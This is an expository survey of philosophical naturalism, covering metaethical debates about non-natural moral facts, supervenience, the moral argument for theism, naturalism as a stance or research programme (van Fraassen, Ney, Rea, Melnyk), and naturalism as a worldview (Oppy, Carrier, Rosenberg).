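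Matthew Bedke argues that if upbringing and evolution gave people all their moral beliefs, and moral facts influenced neither, it would be an astonishing coincidence if many of those beliefs were true. David Enoch, a leading non-naturalist, offers an explanation. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Since natural selection pushed people towards valuing whatever helps them survive, their values would tend to match the moral facts even though neither influenced the other. This resembles Leibniz's theory that mind and body correspond without interacting, except that Leibniz has God arrange the match. The obvious objection is that Enoch starts from a moral belief, that survival is good, when the question is whether we have any reason to trust moral beliefs.

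Enoch has a different argument that such facts exist, which resembles Putnam's argument for numbers. Scientists are entitled to believe in electrons because they cannot explain their observations without them. Enoch thinks we are equally entitled to believe in whatever we cannot deliberate without. Someone who is deciding whether to report a dishonest colleague tries to find the right answer, and this makes sense only if there is one. Enoch sees no reason to limit the entitlement to what we need for explanation.

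Papineau thinks this argument faces many of the objections to Putnam's and some of its own. One is that needing a belief does not make it true. A soldier may need to believe he will survive in order to fight, but that is no evidence that he will. Another is that deliberation may not require anything non-natural. A person can look for the right answer without having any view about what kind of fact makes it right.

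Bedke's paper *A Menagerie of Duties?* supports this second objection. He argues that moral judgements are not beliefs about non-natural properties, because they do not respond to evidence as such beliefs would. A person who came to accept that there are no non-natural properties would still judge that it is wrong to beat up children for fun. By contrast, people who accept that there are no ghosts stop thinking their houses are haunted. If Bedke is right, people's confidence in their moral judgements is not evidence for Enoch's kind of fact.

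### Why there is no moral difference without a natural one

Philosophers say that the moral supervenes on the natural, meaning that no two possible worlds could differ morally without also differing naturally. For example, almost everyone thinks there could not be a world exactly like ours in every natural respect, where Hitler has the same intentions and kills the same people, but does nothing wrong.

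Jackson argues from supervenience to naturalism. Every wrong act has some complete set of natural features. The bully's act has the set N1, some act of theft has N2, and so on for every possible wrong act. By supervenience, any act with N1 must be wrong, and so must any act with N2. Necessarily, then, an act is wrong if and only if it has the long property of having N1 or N2 or any of the rest. Jackson holds that if two properties necessarily belong to exactly the same things, they are one property. He concludes that wrongness is the long property, which is natural because it consists only of natural features.

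Both of his further assumptions are open to doubt. Every figure with three angles has three sides, and vice versa, yet having three angles and having three sides seem to be different properties. Many philosophers also doubt that a long string of features joined by "or" is a genuine property.

McPherson and others make a more cautious argument. Both sides accept supervenience, the claim that two situations cannot differ morally without also differing in their natural facts. Naturalists can explain this easily, because if moral facts are natural facts, a moral difference is a natural difference. Non-naturalists believe that moral properties are quite unlike natural ones, so on their view the connection is puzzling. Naturalism therefore gains support by explaining supervenience.

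Non-naturalists have given several explanations of their own. Enoch appeals to moral laws that hold in every possible world, though one can ask why they must. Leary suggests that some properties are hybrids. For example, it may be part of the nature of pain both that certain brain events are enough for it and that anyone in pain experiences something bad. Pain would then link the natural facts to badness, even if badness itself is basic. In *The Moral Universe* (2024), John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau propose that it is part of the essence of moral properties that non-moral facts fully ground every case of them. They do not explain why moral properties have this essence, but say that every explanation has to end somewhere and that facts about essence are a reasonable place to end. Ridge contrasts this with triangles. We can see why nothing could be triangular without having three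 sides, but it is much less clear why there could not be a property just like wrongness that depended on different facts.

Fine and Rosen go further and deny supervenience. They think that moral principles are necessary in a weaker sense, so a world where the same murders were not wrong is possible, though very remote. Sturgeon says that he accepts supervenience only because he is a naturalist, and that he sees no reason for anyone else to accept it.

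Supervenience is also a problem for some naturalists. As Ridge points out, it is at least as plausible that the moral supervenes on the non-moral as that it supervenes on the natural. If Sturgeon is right that goodness is a natural property no other term describes, his naturalism does not explain why goodness could not vary while all the non-moral facts stayed the same. Jackson's version can explain this, because it identifies moral properties with non-moral ones.

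### Parfit's triviality objection

The British philosopher Derek Parfit tried to improve on Moore's argument by basing it on information instead of meaning. Suppose a naturalist claims that being wrong is the same as causing avoidable suffering. Then "the beating was wrong" and "the beating caused avoidable suffering" state the same fact. Parfit argued that a statement that the two are equivalent would then be trivial, since it would only state that a fact is identical to itself. But it isn't trivial, because people argue about it and change how they live as a result, so he concluded that the naturalist's claim is false.

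Copp and other naturalists answer that "water is H2O" is also informative, although water is the same thing as H2O, because we can learn that two descriptions fit one thing. This reply explains how the naturalist's claim can be informative, but it does not address a related worry about reasoning, which Tanyi (2006) discusses in *Naturalism and Triviality*. Someone who reasons "this would cause avoidable suffering, so I ought not to do it" seems to reach a new conclusion. If the premise and the conclusion state the same fact, it is hard to see what the conclusion adds or why it should have any authority. Tanyi thinks naturalists cannot escape this problem by denying that moral facts reduce to other natural facts, because he finds that kind of naturalism untenable.

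Non-naturalists often say that moral facts are obviously different from natural facts, because moral facts are about what matters and scientific facts are only about how things are. Enoch calls the two "just too different" to be the same. Mark Schroeder, a naturalist, thinks that a person has a reason to do something when it would help satisfy one of her desires, which is a natural fact, and that all other moral facts are facts about reasons. But he does not think that this is what the word "reason" means, so in his view moral concepts are connected by definition to one another and not to scientific concepts. He thinks this gap between the concepts makes the facts seem different too.

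McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, reports that the most influential defences of Moore now concern the role of moral concepts in deciding what to do. An objection based on this role is more promising than one about triviality. Many people think that nobody needs a further reason to care that an act is wrong, but someone can easily ask why she should care that it reduces social cooperation. A naturalist has to explain this difference or argue that it is smaller than it looks.

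### Atheists, theists and moral facts

Suikkanen's *Non-Naturalism and Reference* lists Enoch, Shafer-Landau and Erik Wielenberg among those who believe non-natural moral properties really exist. Wielenberg and Enoch are also atheists. Parfit and T. M. Scanlon also accept irreducible moral truths but do not think these truths require anything extra to exist, so it is unclear whether their view conflicts even with the claim that everything that exists is natural.

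Wielenberg opposes naturalism in metaethics, but in the philosophy of religion his views are hard to distinguish from a naturalist's. He does not believe in God or ghosts, and the moral facts he accepts have no desires and did not create anything. He can accept Draper's source physicalism because moral facts are not minds, and if they have no effects, he can also accept that all causes are natural. Oppy's naturalism likewise leaves questions of value open. Leary notes that naturalism about moral facts is also compatible with the existence of God. A theist may think that God created human beings and that a good human life is one in which certain natural capacities flourish, as many followers of Aristotle do.

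So if Moore was right, he refuted the view that all of reality is natural, but he gave nobody a reason to believe in a god. This matters for the moral argument for theism, which in its simplest form is:

1. If there is no God, there are no objective moral facts.
2. There are objective moral facts.
3. So God exists.

Defenders often support premise 1 by arguing that a purely natural world could not contain real obligations. Even if that is true, the premise does not follow, because moral facts might be non-natural without depending on God. Wielenberg holds that some moral facts are basic and need no further source. Theists who find this unsatisfying usually think that God's existence needs no further source either, so they have to explain why it is better to end the explanation with God than with basic moral facts.

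Moore's open question argument is also a problem for theistic accounts of morality. He thought that defining "good" as "commanded by God" is the same mistake as defining it as "pleasant", since we can always ask whether what God commands is good. Robert Adams, an American philosopher and theist, replied in 1979 much as naturalists do, arguing that wrongness is contrariness to the commands of a loving God, and that this is an identity like that of water and H2O, not a definition. But a theist who uses this reply cannot rely on the open question argument against naturalists, who can give the same reply.

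Supervenience is also a difficulty here. If wrongness is being contrary to God's commands, two worlds could be alike in every natural respect and still differ morally, because God commanded different things in them. A theist can avoid this by saying that a loving God could not have commanded anything else in the same circumstances. But then the natural facts seem to settle what God commands, and it is less clear what the command adds.

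The moral argument is stronger as an argument about probability. Suppose there are non-natural moral facts and our beliefs about them are fairly reliable. A God who knew the moral facts and cared about people would have reason to create creatures who could recognise them. An atheist has to explain this reliability by something like Enoch's match between survival and goodness. The reliability of our moral beliefs is therefore more probable on theism than on atheistic non-naturalism. The argument does not clearly favour theism over moral naturalism, because if wrongness is a natural property with effects, we might learn about it much as we learn about other natural properties.

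How much this helps theists also depends on how reliable our moral beliefs are. Mackie pointed out that they tend to cluster by culture, which suggests that people learn them from those around them. We would not expect this if God had given everyone the same reliable moral sense. A theist can reply that this sense covers only the simplest cases, such as the wrongness of hurting a child for fun. But these are also the cases where evolution and upbringing are most likely to produce agreement without God's help.

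## Naturalism as a stance or research programme

Arguments about theism, the mind and morality usually treat naturalism as a claim that could be true or false. Some philosophers, several of them naturalists, think this is a mistake because naturalists are united by a way of finding things out rather than by any claim about what exists.

Quine's own description is compatible with this. In 1981 he called naturalism the recognition that we should identify and describe reality "within science itself, and not in some prior philosophy". He was telling philosophers where to look for an answer without saying what they would find. Someone who takes his advice might end up believing in sets, as he did, or only in particles.

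### How materialists retrench

Bas van Fraassen makes the best-known case for this view in *Science, Materialism, and False Consciousness* (1995) and *The Empirical Stance* (2002). His main example is materialism. When physicists described things that lacked the features by which materialists had defined matter, materialists dropped those features from their definition rather than conclude that materialism was false.

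For example, no quantum state predicts exactly when a radioactive atom will decay. Materialists who had believed that physical states determine everything gave up that belief and remained materialists. Van Fraassen thinks they would do the same if brain states turned out only to make human actions more or less probable. They "know how to retrench", as he puts it, so the belief they gave up cannot have been what made them materialists.

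Van Fraassen concludes that materialism is a stance. His *Reply to LLT/Phil-Studies '03 on The Empirical Stance*, which answers three critics, repeats the book's definition of a stance as an attitude, commitment or approach, or a cluster of these that may include some beliefs. In his view, materialists defer to what scientists currently say about the world and are strongly inclined to think this account is nearly complete. He calls it false consciousness when they mistake this deference for a factual belief.

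Materialists may instead have held a core thesis throughout this history, that no minds are basic. They gave up determinism and solid, impenetrable matter, but nothing physicists discovered required them to accept basic minds. If van Fraassen is right, materialists would find a way to go on calling themselves materialists even if scientists established that immaterial souls exist and move matter. But if most of them would then admit that they had been wrong, their materialism did include a thesis.

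Van Fraassen is an empiricist, and he has a further reason for thinking that such positions are not theses. Empiricists hold that every belief about the world rests on experience and could turn out to be false. If empiricism is itself a belief about the world, it too could turn out to be false, so empiricists can hardly use it as the standard for criticising everyone else's beliefs. Treating empiricism as a stance avoids this problem, but two of the critics, Peter Lipton and Paul Teller, argued that an empiricist who does so can no longer say that metaphysicians are simply making a mistake.

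In *Naturalizing Metaphysics*, Chakravartty uses the idea of a stance to explain why people with the same evidence differ in how much they believe. Suppose immunologists find that vaccinated people have milder symptoms. One person believes only that vaccination and milder symptoms go together. Another also believes in the antibodies that immunologists use to explain this, and a third accepts a metaphysical theory about what the antibodies are ultimately made of. Chakravartty thinks that how far each person goes depends on their attitudes, aims and policies for assessing evidence, and that argument is unlikely to settle who is right.

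In *The scientistic stance*, Ladyman (2011) tries to reconcile van Fraassen's empiricists, who admire scientists' readiness to test and revise their theories, with his materialists, who take the resulting picture of the world to be true. Ladyman and Don Ross had already argued in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007) that metaphysicians should only unify scientific theories, giving priority to fundamental physics. They do not regard this restriction as a matter of taste, because they argue that the success of science vindicates whatever metaphysical assumptions a naturalist has to make.

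### Ney's oath

In 2008 Alyssa Ney used van Fraassen's idea to answer Hempel's dilemma. She proposed that physicalists take an oath to go in their ontology (their account of what exists) "everywhere and only where physics leads". An oath is not true or false, so physicalists do not have to say that today's physics is correct or that a finished physics would be.

Ney describes the attitude more fully in *Physicalism, Not Scientism*. Physicalists believe in the things current physics describes, such as electrons and curved space-time. They reject whatever they have good reason to think physics could never accommodate, such as Cartesian souls and vital forces. They also expect physicists to keep improving their theories.

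This still commits them to some false beliefs. Physicists have almost no idea what dark matter and dark energy are, though these make up about 95% of the universe, and they have yet to combine quantum theory with general relativity. Ney compares the physicalist to an author who has checked every statement in a book but admits in the preface that it probably contains an error. The author has good reason to believe each statement and also to think that one of them is false. Ney adds that when physicists replace a theory, they often keep the things it described and explain them by something deeper.

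Unlike Melnyk's 1997 definition, the oath does not tie physicalism to the physics of a particular time. On Ney's account, someone in the seventeenth century could have had the same attitude as a physicalist today and held very different beliefs because of it.

In practice, though, Ney's physicalists do not go only where physics leads. Nobody has explained in physical terms why pain hurts, but she allows physicalists to believe that it does, provided there is no compelling reason to think that physics could never explain it. She also allows ordinary perception to count against a physical theory. Quantum mechanics seems to imply that a cat could be neither definitely alive nor definitely dead, and a physicalist may take the fact that nobody has ever seen such a cat as a reason to revise the theory. These allowances make her physicalist more sensible than the oath suggests, but also harder to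 distinguish from an open-minded person who respects physics.

### Rea's research programme

Michael Rea, a philosopher at Notre Dame and a critic of naturalism, gave the most detailed argument that naturalism is not a thesis. He made it in his book *World Without Design* (2002), and Rea, in *How Successful Is Naturalism?*, presents a shorter version:

1. Naturalists respect the methods of science above all others and follow science wherever it leads.
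2. If naturalism were a thesis, it would be a thesis about what exists, about knowledge or about philosophical method.
3. Naturalists themselves think that scientific findings might overthrow any thesis of these kinds.
4. So if naturalism were a thesis, following science might force naturalists to give up naturalism, and they could remain naturalists only by clinging to the thesis dogmatically.
5. Dogmatism of that sort conflicts with step 1.
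6. So naturalism is not a thesis. It is a disposition to treat the methods of science, and those alone, as basic sources of evidence.

Step 4 is the weakest, because people can believe something, admit that evidence might refute it, and intend to drop it if that happens. A geologist who accepts continental drift, but would stop accepting it if the continents turned out not to move, is not dogmatic. A naturalist could likewise say that she would stop being one if scientists discovered a god.

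Rea calls a source of evidence "basic" for a person who trusts it without relying on independent evidence that it is reliable. Most people trust their memory in this way. He calls a set of dispositions to trust particular sources as basic a research programme. Intuitionists add rational intuition to the sources that naturalists trust, and supernaturalists add religious experience.

Naturalism defined this way does not exclude any of the five test cases in advance. Suppose a naturalist investigates religious experience, finds it reliable, and comes to believe in God because of it. Rea says that this naturalist has not become a supernaturalist, since she trusts religious experience only because scientific methods support its reliability. By contrast, an atheist who trusts moral intuition without such support is not a naturalist. Rea's naturalism is therefore very different from the view that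 no mind is basic, and many people hold one without the other.

Rea argues that since a research programme is not a claim, nobody can refute it by showing that it entails something false. For the same reason, he rejects the common charge that naturalism refutes itself. This gives naturalists only limited protection, because Rea also thinks that a programme can be self-defeating by generating evidence for its own rejection, as he argues intuitionism does.

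Rea's most striking claim is that nobody can adopt a research programme on the basis of evidence. A person can recognise something as evidence only if they are already disposed to treat things of that kind as evidence, so evidence is available only within a programme. Rea infers that there is no rational basis for saying that everyone should be a naturalist. In *Naturalism and Ontology*, a 2005 reply to a hostile review by Dale Jacquette, he stresses that this does not make naturalism irrational, and allows that there may even be one programme that every right-thinking person ought to adopt.

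### From statues to souls

Rea also thinks that anyone who adopts the naturalist programme must give up materialism. His argument starts from modal properties, which concern what must or could be true of a thing. For example, a statue could not survive being squashed flat, but the clay it is made of could.

1. Naturalists should believe only what they can justify by the methods of science.
2. Those methods justify believing in material objects with modal properties. They do not justify believing that objects have these properties independently of minds, unless the simplicity or convenience of a theory counts as evidence that it is true.
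3. Constructivists hold that modal properties depend on minds. This would explain how people know about such properties, and also why convenient theories tend to be true.
4. So naturalists should be constructivists, whether or not they count convenience as evidence.
5. The modal properties of minds cannot themselves depend on minds.
6. So minds are not material objects, and naturalists should be dualists.

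Rea defends step 2 by asking how scientists could discover a modal property. They can see that a piece of clay has the shape of a statue, but they cannot see that something there *must* keep that shape to survive. The supposed fact also doesn't help them explain anything they observe. Crawford Elder suggested a way round this, taking the fact that gold melts at 1063°C, while each of the other metals has its own fixed melting point, as evidence that gold has its melting point essentially. Rea replies that Elder assumes, without showing, that gold would have this essential property whatever anyone thought.

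Step 5 depends on a worry about circularity. If minds were brains, and if brains had their modal properties only because of minds, there would have to be minds before there could be brains. Rea adds that naturalists who become dualists will have trouble believing in other people's minds. Naturalists usually object that souls explain nothing about behaviour, and if that is true, other people's behaviour gives no reason to think they have souls.

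Rea thinks nothing could refute naturalism, so he charges it instead with "dissonance", which he defines as a conflict between the views that a position commits people to and the attitudes or values that partly make up the position. Almost all naturalists assume that reality contains only things that scientists can investigate, and Rea thinks that their own programme leads them to souls, which scientists cannot investigate. A dissonant position is unpleasant, not irrational, but he thinks unpleasantness is a serious fault in a position that people adopt without evidence.

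Naturalists might reply that if souls explain something, they belong to science. Rea finds this hard to accept from people who have always said that souls explain nothing and lie beyond science. But a naturalist of Rea's kind has no settled list of what exists. If the argument were sound, she could revise her view of what exists, as van Fraassen's materialists do. Rea answers that replacing a world of atoms with a world of fields is a much smaller change than giving up the idea that science covers everything. That may be so, but then naturalists hold at least one belief about reality so firmly that it looks like part of their naturalism. Rea set out to deny that naturalism includes any such belief.

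Van Fraassen's empiricists can escape the argument by declining to explain how people know about modal properties. Rea says that naturalists cannot, because they treat scientific methods as sources of evidence and so must think that these methods lead to the truth. Scientists often choose a theory because it explains the most, so naturalists must accept that good explanations tend to be true, including explanations that mention souls.

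Bryant (2024), in *Naturalized Metaphysics without Scientific Realism*, challenges the link between naturalism and the truth of scientific theories. She imagines a philosopher who thinks that our best science is substantially false but still wants metaphysicians to engage with it. This philosopher has to explain why such metaphysics is better than metaphysics that ignores science, and better than no metaphysics at all. Bryant suggests several answers. Philosophers who work out what kinds of thing a science refers to can help scientists organise large, inconsistent sets of data. A false theory that unifies several sciences might also make the world easier to understand, as simplified models do.

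These are reasons for doing metaphysics in a naturalist way, but not for believing the results. Bryant's philosopher does not have to accept Rea's souls, because she does not infer that something exists on the grounds that it would be a good explanation. She also falls outside Rea's definition, since she does not treat scientific methods as evidence for what the world is like. Naturalists who want to deny that ghosts and gods exist need more than reasons of this kind.

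### Melnyk's replies

*Rea on Naturalism* (Melnyk 2004) disputes three of Rea's claims. The first is that naturalism is not a thesis. Rea argues that a high regard for scientific method lies at the heart of naturalism, so no belief about the world could be what naturalism is, though people can still believe, for example, that impersonal laws govern every event. Melnyk objects that such regard already sounds like a set of dispositions, so Rea has assumed what he meant to prove. Melnyk also doubts that the word "naturalism" names any single thing that could have a heart.

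The second claim is that nobody can adopt a research programme on the basis of evidence. Melnyk agrees that nobody can justify all their dispositions at once, but he thinks people can assess one while relying on the others, as sailors can replace one plank of a raft while standing on the rest. Naturalists and supernaturalists both trust scientific methods and want their beliefs to be coherent. They could therefore ask together whether religious experiences agree with one another, whether they fit what people know from other sources, and whether there is a plausible account of how they arise. If the answers were bad enough, a supernaturalist would have reason to stop trusting religious experience, and by doing so she would become a naturalist.

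In his reply to Jacquette, Rea considers a supernaturalist in this position. He says that evidence may lead her to abandon her programme but cannot determine what she should adopt instead. She could keep religious experience and give up science, or stop caring about coherence. He thinks that once she sees the conflict, all her preferences are equally open to question.

That is hard to believe. A supernaturalist who gives up religious experience loses only one source, while one who gives up science has to distrust most of what she knows. She can still use perception and memory as evidence while she decides whether to give up religious experience. Rea is right about movement in the other direction. To become a supernaturalist, a naturalist would have to trust religious experience *without* evidence that it is reliable, and by definition evidence cannot bring her to do that. So evidence can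 support dropping a basic source but not adding one, which gives the programme with fewer sources an advantage that Rea does not allow.

The third claim is that naturalists cannot justify believing in mind-independent material objects. Rea thinks that a dog's survival from Monday to Tuesday depends on its essential properties, which scientific methods cannot reveal. Melnyk suggests that it may depend only on whether a stage of the dog's life on Tuesday has the right relation to a stage on Monday, where people's concept of a dog determines which relation is right. Whether anything in the world fits the concept is still an objective matter. Alternatively, naturalists could say that there are no lasting dogs, only successions of dog-stages, in which case the world would look exactly the same.

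These replies also weaken the step to dualism. Even if people's concepts determine which changes a statue, a dog or even a brain can survive, the stages of matter need not depend on anyone's concepts. Some of those stages could think, and thus form concepts, before anybody had a view about what counts as the same brain, so no immaterial mind would have to come first.

### Naturalism as a paradigm

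Melnyk once thought that sorting out the meaning of "naturalism" was mostly a waste of time, but he changes his mind in *Naturalism As A Philosophical Paradigm*. He conjectures that naturalism is a paradigm in philosophy, an idea he borrows from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Kuhn used "paradigm" for the shared commitments that guide a group of scientists, such as which problems they think worth solving and their very general assumptions about their subject. Unlike Rea's research programme, Melnyk's paradigm includes a claim about what the world is like.

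The claim is that whenever someone acts, chooses or believes for a reason, that event either has an explanation by laws or consists of something that does. Richard Swinburne, by contrast, thinks that a person's reasons can explain an action without any law. Stories about poltergeists, miracles and the creation of the world all involve agents whose actions no law explains, so naturalists reject them. A believer in poltergeists could insist that laws do explain what they do, but Melnyk has never heard of one who did and suspects that poltergeists would then no longer be thrilling.

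Laws of experience like those Chalmers proposes would be natural by this test, since Melnyk does not require that everything be physical. The test does not directly exclude numbers either. But Melnyk thinks people could know about them only by some special act of grasping that no law explains, so his naturalist has an indirect reason to reject them.

He thinks there is evidence for the claim. Scientists have explained the weather, the spread of disease and the origin of species without appealing to anyone's purposes. They have also found that many kinds of mental activity, from mental arithmetic to deciding to move a finger, require activity in particular areas of the brain, and they have found no kind that does not.

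Three commitments about method follow. Naturalists treat a theory's conflict with the claim that everything is natural as a reason against the theory. They expect that scientific methods can, in principle, explain anything that people can understand and that is not causally cut off from them. They also reject a priori philosophical knowledge.

The first of these answers Rea's worry about dogmatism. A conflict with naturalism counts against a theory only as strongly as the evidence supports naturalism, so naturalists could accept a good enough theory despite the conflict. They can therefore have a thesis and still follow science. The two accounts also differ on why naturalists trust scientific methods. Rea's naturalists begin with that trust and believe whatever results, whereas Melnyk's trust the methods so widely partly because of what they believe about the world.

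Whether many naturalists think like this is a factual question. Melnyk offers his account as a hypothesis in the psychology and sociology of philosophy, and admits that he has no evidence for it beyond its plausibility.

### Whether a stance can do without a claim

Raleigh thinks the word "naturalism" is empty, and argues in *The Emptiness of Naturalism* that treating naturalism as a stance does not help. Suppose two philosophers both take Ney's oath. One believes in numbers because she agrees with Quine that physics cannot do without them, while the other agrees with Field that they are a useful fiction. Each thinks the other has broken the oath, and no experiment will show who is right. Chalmers could also take the oath, on the grounds that scientists accept conscious experience and sometimes treat as basic what they cannot otherwise explain.

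Although the oath does not settle these cases, it does rule out believing in a ghost because of a family legend, or in God because of a revelation, since neither belief comes from following physics. People who share a stance can agree on which reasons to accept and still disagree about where those reasons lead. In the same way, jurors who swear to decide on the evidence often disagree about the verdict, but their oath still limits the reasons they may use.

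In *Why Naturalism cannot (Merely) be an Attitude*, Spiegel (2022) argues that naturalists can either give reasons for their attitude or refuse to, and that if they give reasons, they are defending a claim. Spiegel restates Ney's oath as the claim that it is justified to base one's whole ontology on the results of physics, and Rea's programme as the claim that philosophers ought to align their beliefs with the natural sciences because philosophy is continuous with them. Spiegel argues that the old objections then return. Hempel's dilemma applies to the first claim, and the second does not seem to be something that natural scientists could justify.

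He is right that there is a claim, and Ney more or less supplies it when she says that the explanatory success of physics supports her attitude. But Hempel's dilemma does not apply to it so easily. The dilemma concerns the claim that the world is as physics describes it. The claim that people should rely on physics is different and could be true even if current physics contains errors, just as hikers should follow the best available map although it probably has mistakes. The objection to Rea's version is more serious, since it is not obvious how scientific methods could show that philosophers ought to use only scientific methods.

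Spiegel thinks that if naturalists refuse to give reasons for their attitude, it is beyond argument and can no longer be called rational or irrational. He thinks philosophical attitudes are more like views on the death penalty, which people have to justify, than like a preference for vanilla over strawberry ice cream.

Spiegel suggests that naturalists can either go back to defending a thesis or admit that naturalism is a worldview that people now take for granted, much as medieval Europeans took theism for granted. The second option describes how some philosophers become naturalists, but it gives others no reason to do so.

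## Naturalism as a complete worldview

A worldview is a set of beliefs about what exists, how we know about it, what minds are and what has value. Christianity is a worldview, and people who give up religion often treat naturalism as a replacement. But denying that gods and ghosts exist doesn't settle whether lying is wrong or whether life has a point. Naturalism could therefore be a complete worldview or just a belief that many worldviews share.

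The historian Richard Carrier compares naturalism to Christianity in Internet Infidels' *Defending Naturalism as a Worldview* (2003), his reply to Rea's view that naturalism is only a research programme. There are hundreds of complete Christian worldviews, each adding something to whatever they have in common, and probably nobody believes only the common part. If naturalism is similar, there are many naturalist worldviews, and we can ask what they share and what each one adds.

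### Oppy's four claims

Oppy sets out what they share in his essay *Naturalism*. He makes four claims:

1. Metaphysical: "natural reality exhausts causal reality". Only natural things cause anything, and all their causal properties are natural.
2. Epistemological: well-established science is our "touchstone" for finding out what causes there are. Naturalists accept all the causal entities, properties and explanations that well-established science accepts, and no others.
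3. Psychological: everything with a mind is either an organism that evolved relatively recently or something that such organisms make up or produce.
4. Evaluative: no part or aspect of reality is divine, sacred or worthy of worship.

The epistemological claim refers to current science, but it avoids the trouble with defining "natural" by current science because it is a policy about what to accept. An undiscovered particle can be natural even though naturalists do not yet believe in it. The policy does not define "natural" in the metaphysical claim, which Oppy explains mainly by listing what it excludes, from angels to telepathy.

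The psychological claim covers people and other animals, and perhaps also institutions, ant colonies and AI systems. It excludes a thinking cloud of gas, and it seems to exclude the view that particles have always had some faint experience, although some who hold that view call themselves naturalists. Taken alone, the psychological claim might allow a dead woman's ghost, since an organism produced it, but the metaphysical claim excludes the ghost.

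Oppy needs the evaluative claim to exclude pantheists, who identify God with the natural world. In an earlier essay, *Arguments for Atheism*, he defined naturalism only by its claim about causes, and noticed that this definition made pantheism a version of naturalism. He now says that the stars and the earth are awesome but not sacred.

Oppy insists that these claims are nowhere near a theory of everything. Some naturalists think there are truths about value for us to discover, others that value judgements only express desires, and others that nothing has value. Some think beliefs are brain states, and others deny that anyone has beliefs. Some think numbers exist, and others disagree. He holds that naturalism includes no position on these questions, so a naturalist whose theory of morality fails can adopt another and still be a naturalist. On his account, naturalism is a component of worldviews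 rather than a worldview itself.

### The argument from minimal commitment

Oppy (2017), in *An Argument for Atheism from Naturalism*, reasons that naturalism is simpler than theism and explains everything at least as well, so we have good reason to prefer it. Together with what he says in his other essays, the argument is roughly this:

1. Any adequate theory of everything accepts the causes that well-established science accepts.
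2. The best naturalistic theories accept those causes and no others.
3. Theistic theories accept those causes and at least one more.
4. If the extra cause does not improve the explanation of anything, the theory without it is better.
5. God does not improve the explanation of anything.
6. So the best naturalistic theories are better than theistic ones.

Oppy defends step 1 by describing how scientists work. They aim at agreement among all experts, repeat one another's experiments and have institutions that protect the honesty of research, so where they agree it makes no sense to believe anything else. Believers in non-natural causes have never reached such agreement. He concludes that anyone who wants the highest expected ratio of true beliefs to false ones should suppose that there are no such causes.

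This supports not believing in God better than it supports denying that God exists. An agnostic who accepts all of established science and has no opinion about anything further runs less risk of error than a naturalist who says that there is nothing further. Oppy therefore depends heavily on step 5. In *Arguments for Atheism* he defends it by going through the things that theists say God explains.

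Oppy begins with the existence of causes. Either causes go back forever or there was a first state, which either had to exist or just happened to exist. Theists have the same options, but they include God among the causes. Oppy asks why, if God can exist necessarily, the first state of the natural world can't. He can fairly say that theists have no advantage here unless God is a better candidate for necessary existence than matter is. But scientists have not established that anything natural exists necessarily, so a naturalist who claims this also goes beyond established science.

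Many theists think that God is a better candidate. In a book-length debate with Oppy, Kenneth Pearce argues that God explains why there is something rather than nothing. Feser (2021), in *Oppy on Thomistic cosmological arguments*, complains that Oppy does not properly engage with the metaphysics behind such explanations.

McNabb and DeVito (2022), in *Ockham on the Side of the Angels*, give an example of that metaphysics. Hot coffee could become cold, so it combines what it is with what it could be. Some theists in the tradition of Aquinas think that God alone has no unrealised potential, and that everything else exists in a lesser way, by sharing in existence itself. The quarks in a naturalist's account still combine the actual and the potential, so these theists think that their account of ultimate reality is simpler. But McNabb and DeVito claim only that people who already accept this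 metaphysics can resist Oppy's argument, and they give others no reason to count in this way.

Oppy treats fine-tuning much as he treats the first cause. If the constants of nature allow life because God wanted them to, then either God had to want this or God just happened to want it, and we could equally say that the constants had to be as they are or just happened to be. This reply is weaker than his reply about the first cause, because theists can leave God's wishes unexplained and still argue that a universe fit for life is more probable if there is a God. Similarly, if a woman opens a stranger's safe at the first attempt, "she knew the combination" is a better explanation than a lucky guess, even if we don't know how she knew it, because it makes her success much more likely. To answer this argument, naturalists have to compare probabilities.

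Oppy's reply about consciousness has the same gap. Theists who connect experience with God or souls must say what the connection is, and he thinks their options are the same as a naturalist's. That is a good answer to anyone who says theists know how brains and experience are connected, but it doesn't address the claim, which Draper grants, that experience is more to be expected if a mind came first.

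His argument about the meaning of life is stronger. If the natural world can get meaning only from something outside it, then God and the world taken together have no meaning, because nothing is outside them. If God can give meaning to that whole from within it, it is unclear why people cannot do the same for the natural world. Religious experience also supports his view, because people have reported meeting an enormous variety of gods, demons and fairies. Naturalists can treat all these reports alike, whereas a believer in one religion has to accept some and explain away the rest.

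Oppy thinks this is the most promising kind of argument for atheism, but he admits that it is incomplete and doubts that anyone could finish it even in principle. His naturalism is hard to undermine because it claims so little. A ghost that slammed doors would refute the metaphysical claim and every worldview built on it, but a thinking cloud of gas would refute only the psychological claim. The failure of a theory about value, belief or numbers would not count against his naturalism, because he never promised such a theory.

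### From experience to naturalism

Oppy compares theories that people already hold. Carrier tries to show that everyone should start from the same evidence, and that naturalism is where it leads:

1. Everyone has goals, and people can reach many of them only by predicting their future experiences.
2. So everyone should trust whatever evidence they need for reliable predictions.
3. False beliefs make predictions worse, so nobody should treat as basic any evidence that could be false.
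4. The only evidence that cannot be false is raw experience. A man may be wrong that there is a computer in front of him, but not that he is experiencing a certain pattern of colours.
5. So everyone should be a "basic empiricist", who takes raw experience as basic and justifies everything else by it, including the methods of science.
6. The facts that we discover in this way support naturalism more than any other worldview.
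7. So everyone should be a naturalist.

Step 5 does not fit well with step 2, because raw experience at one moment is not enough to predict anything. A woman who expects a hot kettle to burn her has to remember earlier burns and assume that kettles will behave as they did before. Her memory could be wrong, and she cannot check it without relying on memory. Carrier could count memory as basic evidence because nobody can predict anything without it. That would still leave out religious experience, which most people do not need for predictions, but he would have to give up the rule that basic evidence cannot be false.

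Step 6 matters more, because a basic empiricist could look at fine-tuning or consciousness and become a theist, so Carrier still has to win all the arguments about particular evidence. He accepts this risk, and says he would stop being a naturalist if scientists proved that supernatural things exist, though he would still be a basic empiricist.

Carrier says that a worldview includes metaphysics, a theory of knowledge and ethics, but his argument, if it works, establishes only the metaphysics. He thinks naturalists agree that minds depend on nature and not the other way around. He promises the other two parts in a separate book, *Sense and Goodness without God*.

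### Rosenberg and Carroll on what physics leaves

Alex Rosenberg, a philosopher of science at Duke University, thinks that naturalist metaphysics determines the rest of a worldview. *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality* (National Humanities Center, 2009) summarises his own, which he happily calls "scientism", a word critics use for exaggerated respect for science. He holds that everything consists of fermions and bosons, the two families of elementary particles, and that the facts about them fix all other facts. Physicists since Newton have explained the world without purposes, and Darwin explained why living things look designed without having been designed. Rosenberg infers that there are no purposes anywhere, even in human affairs.

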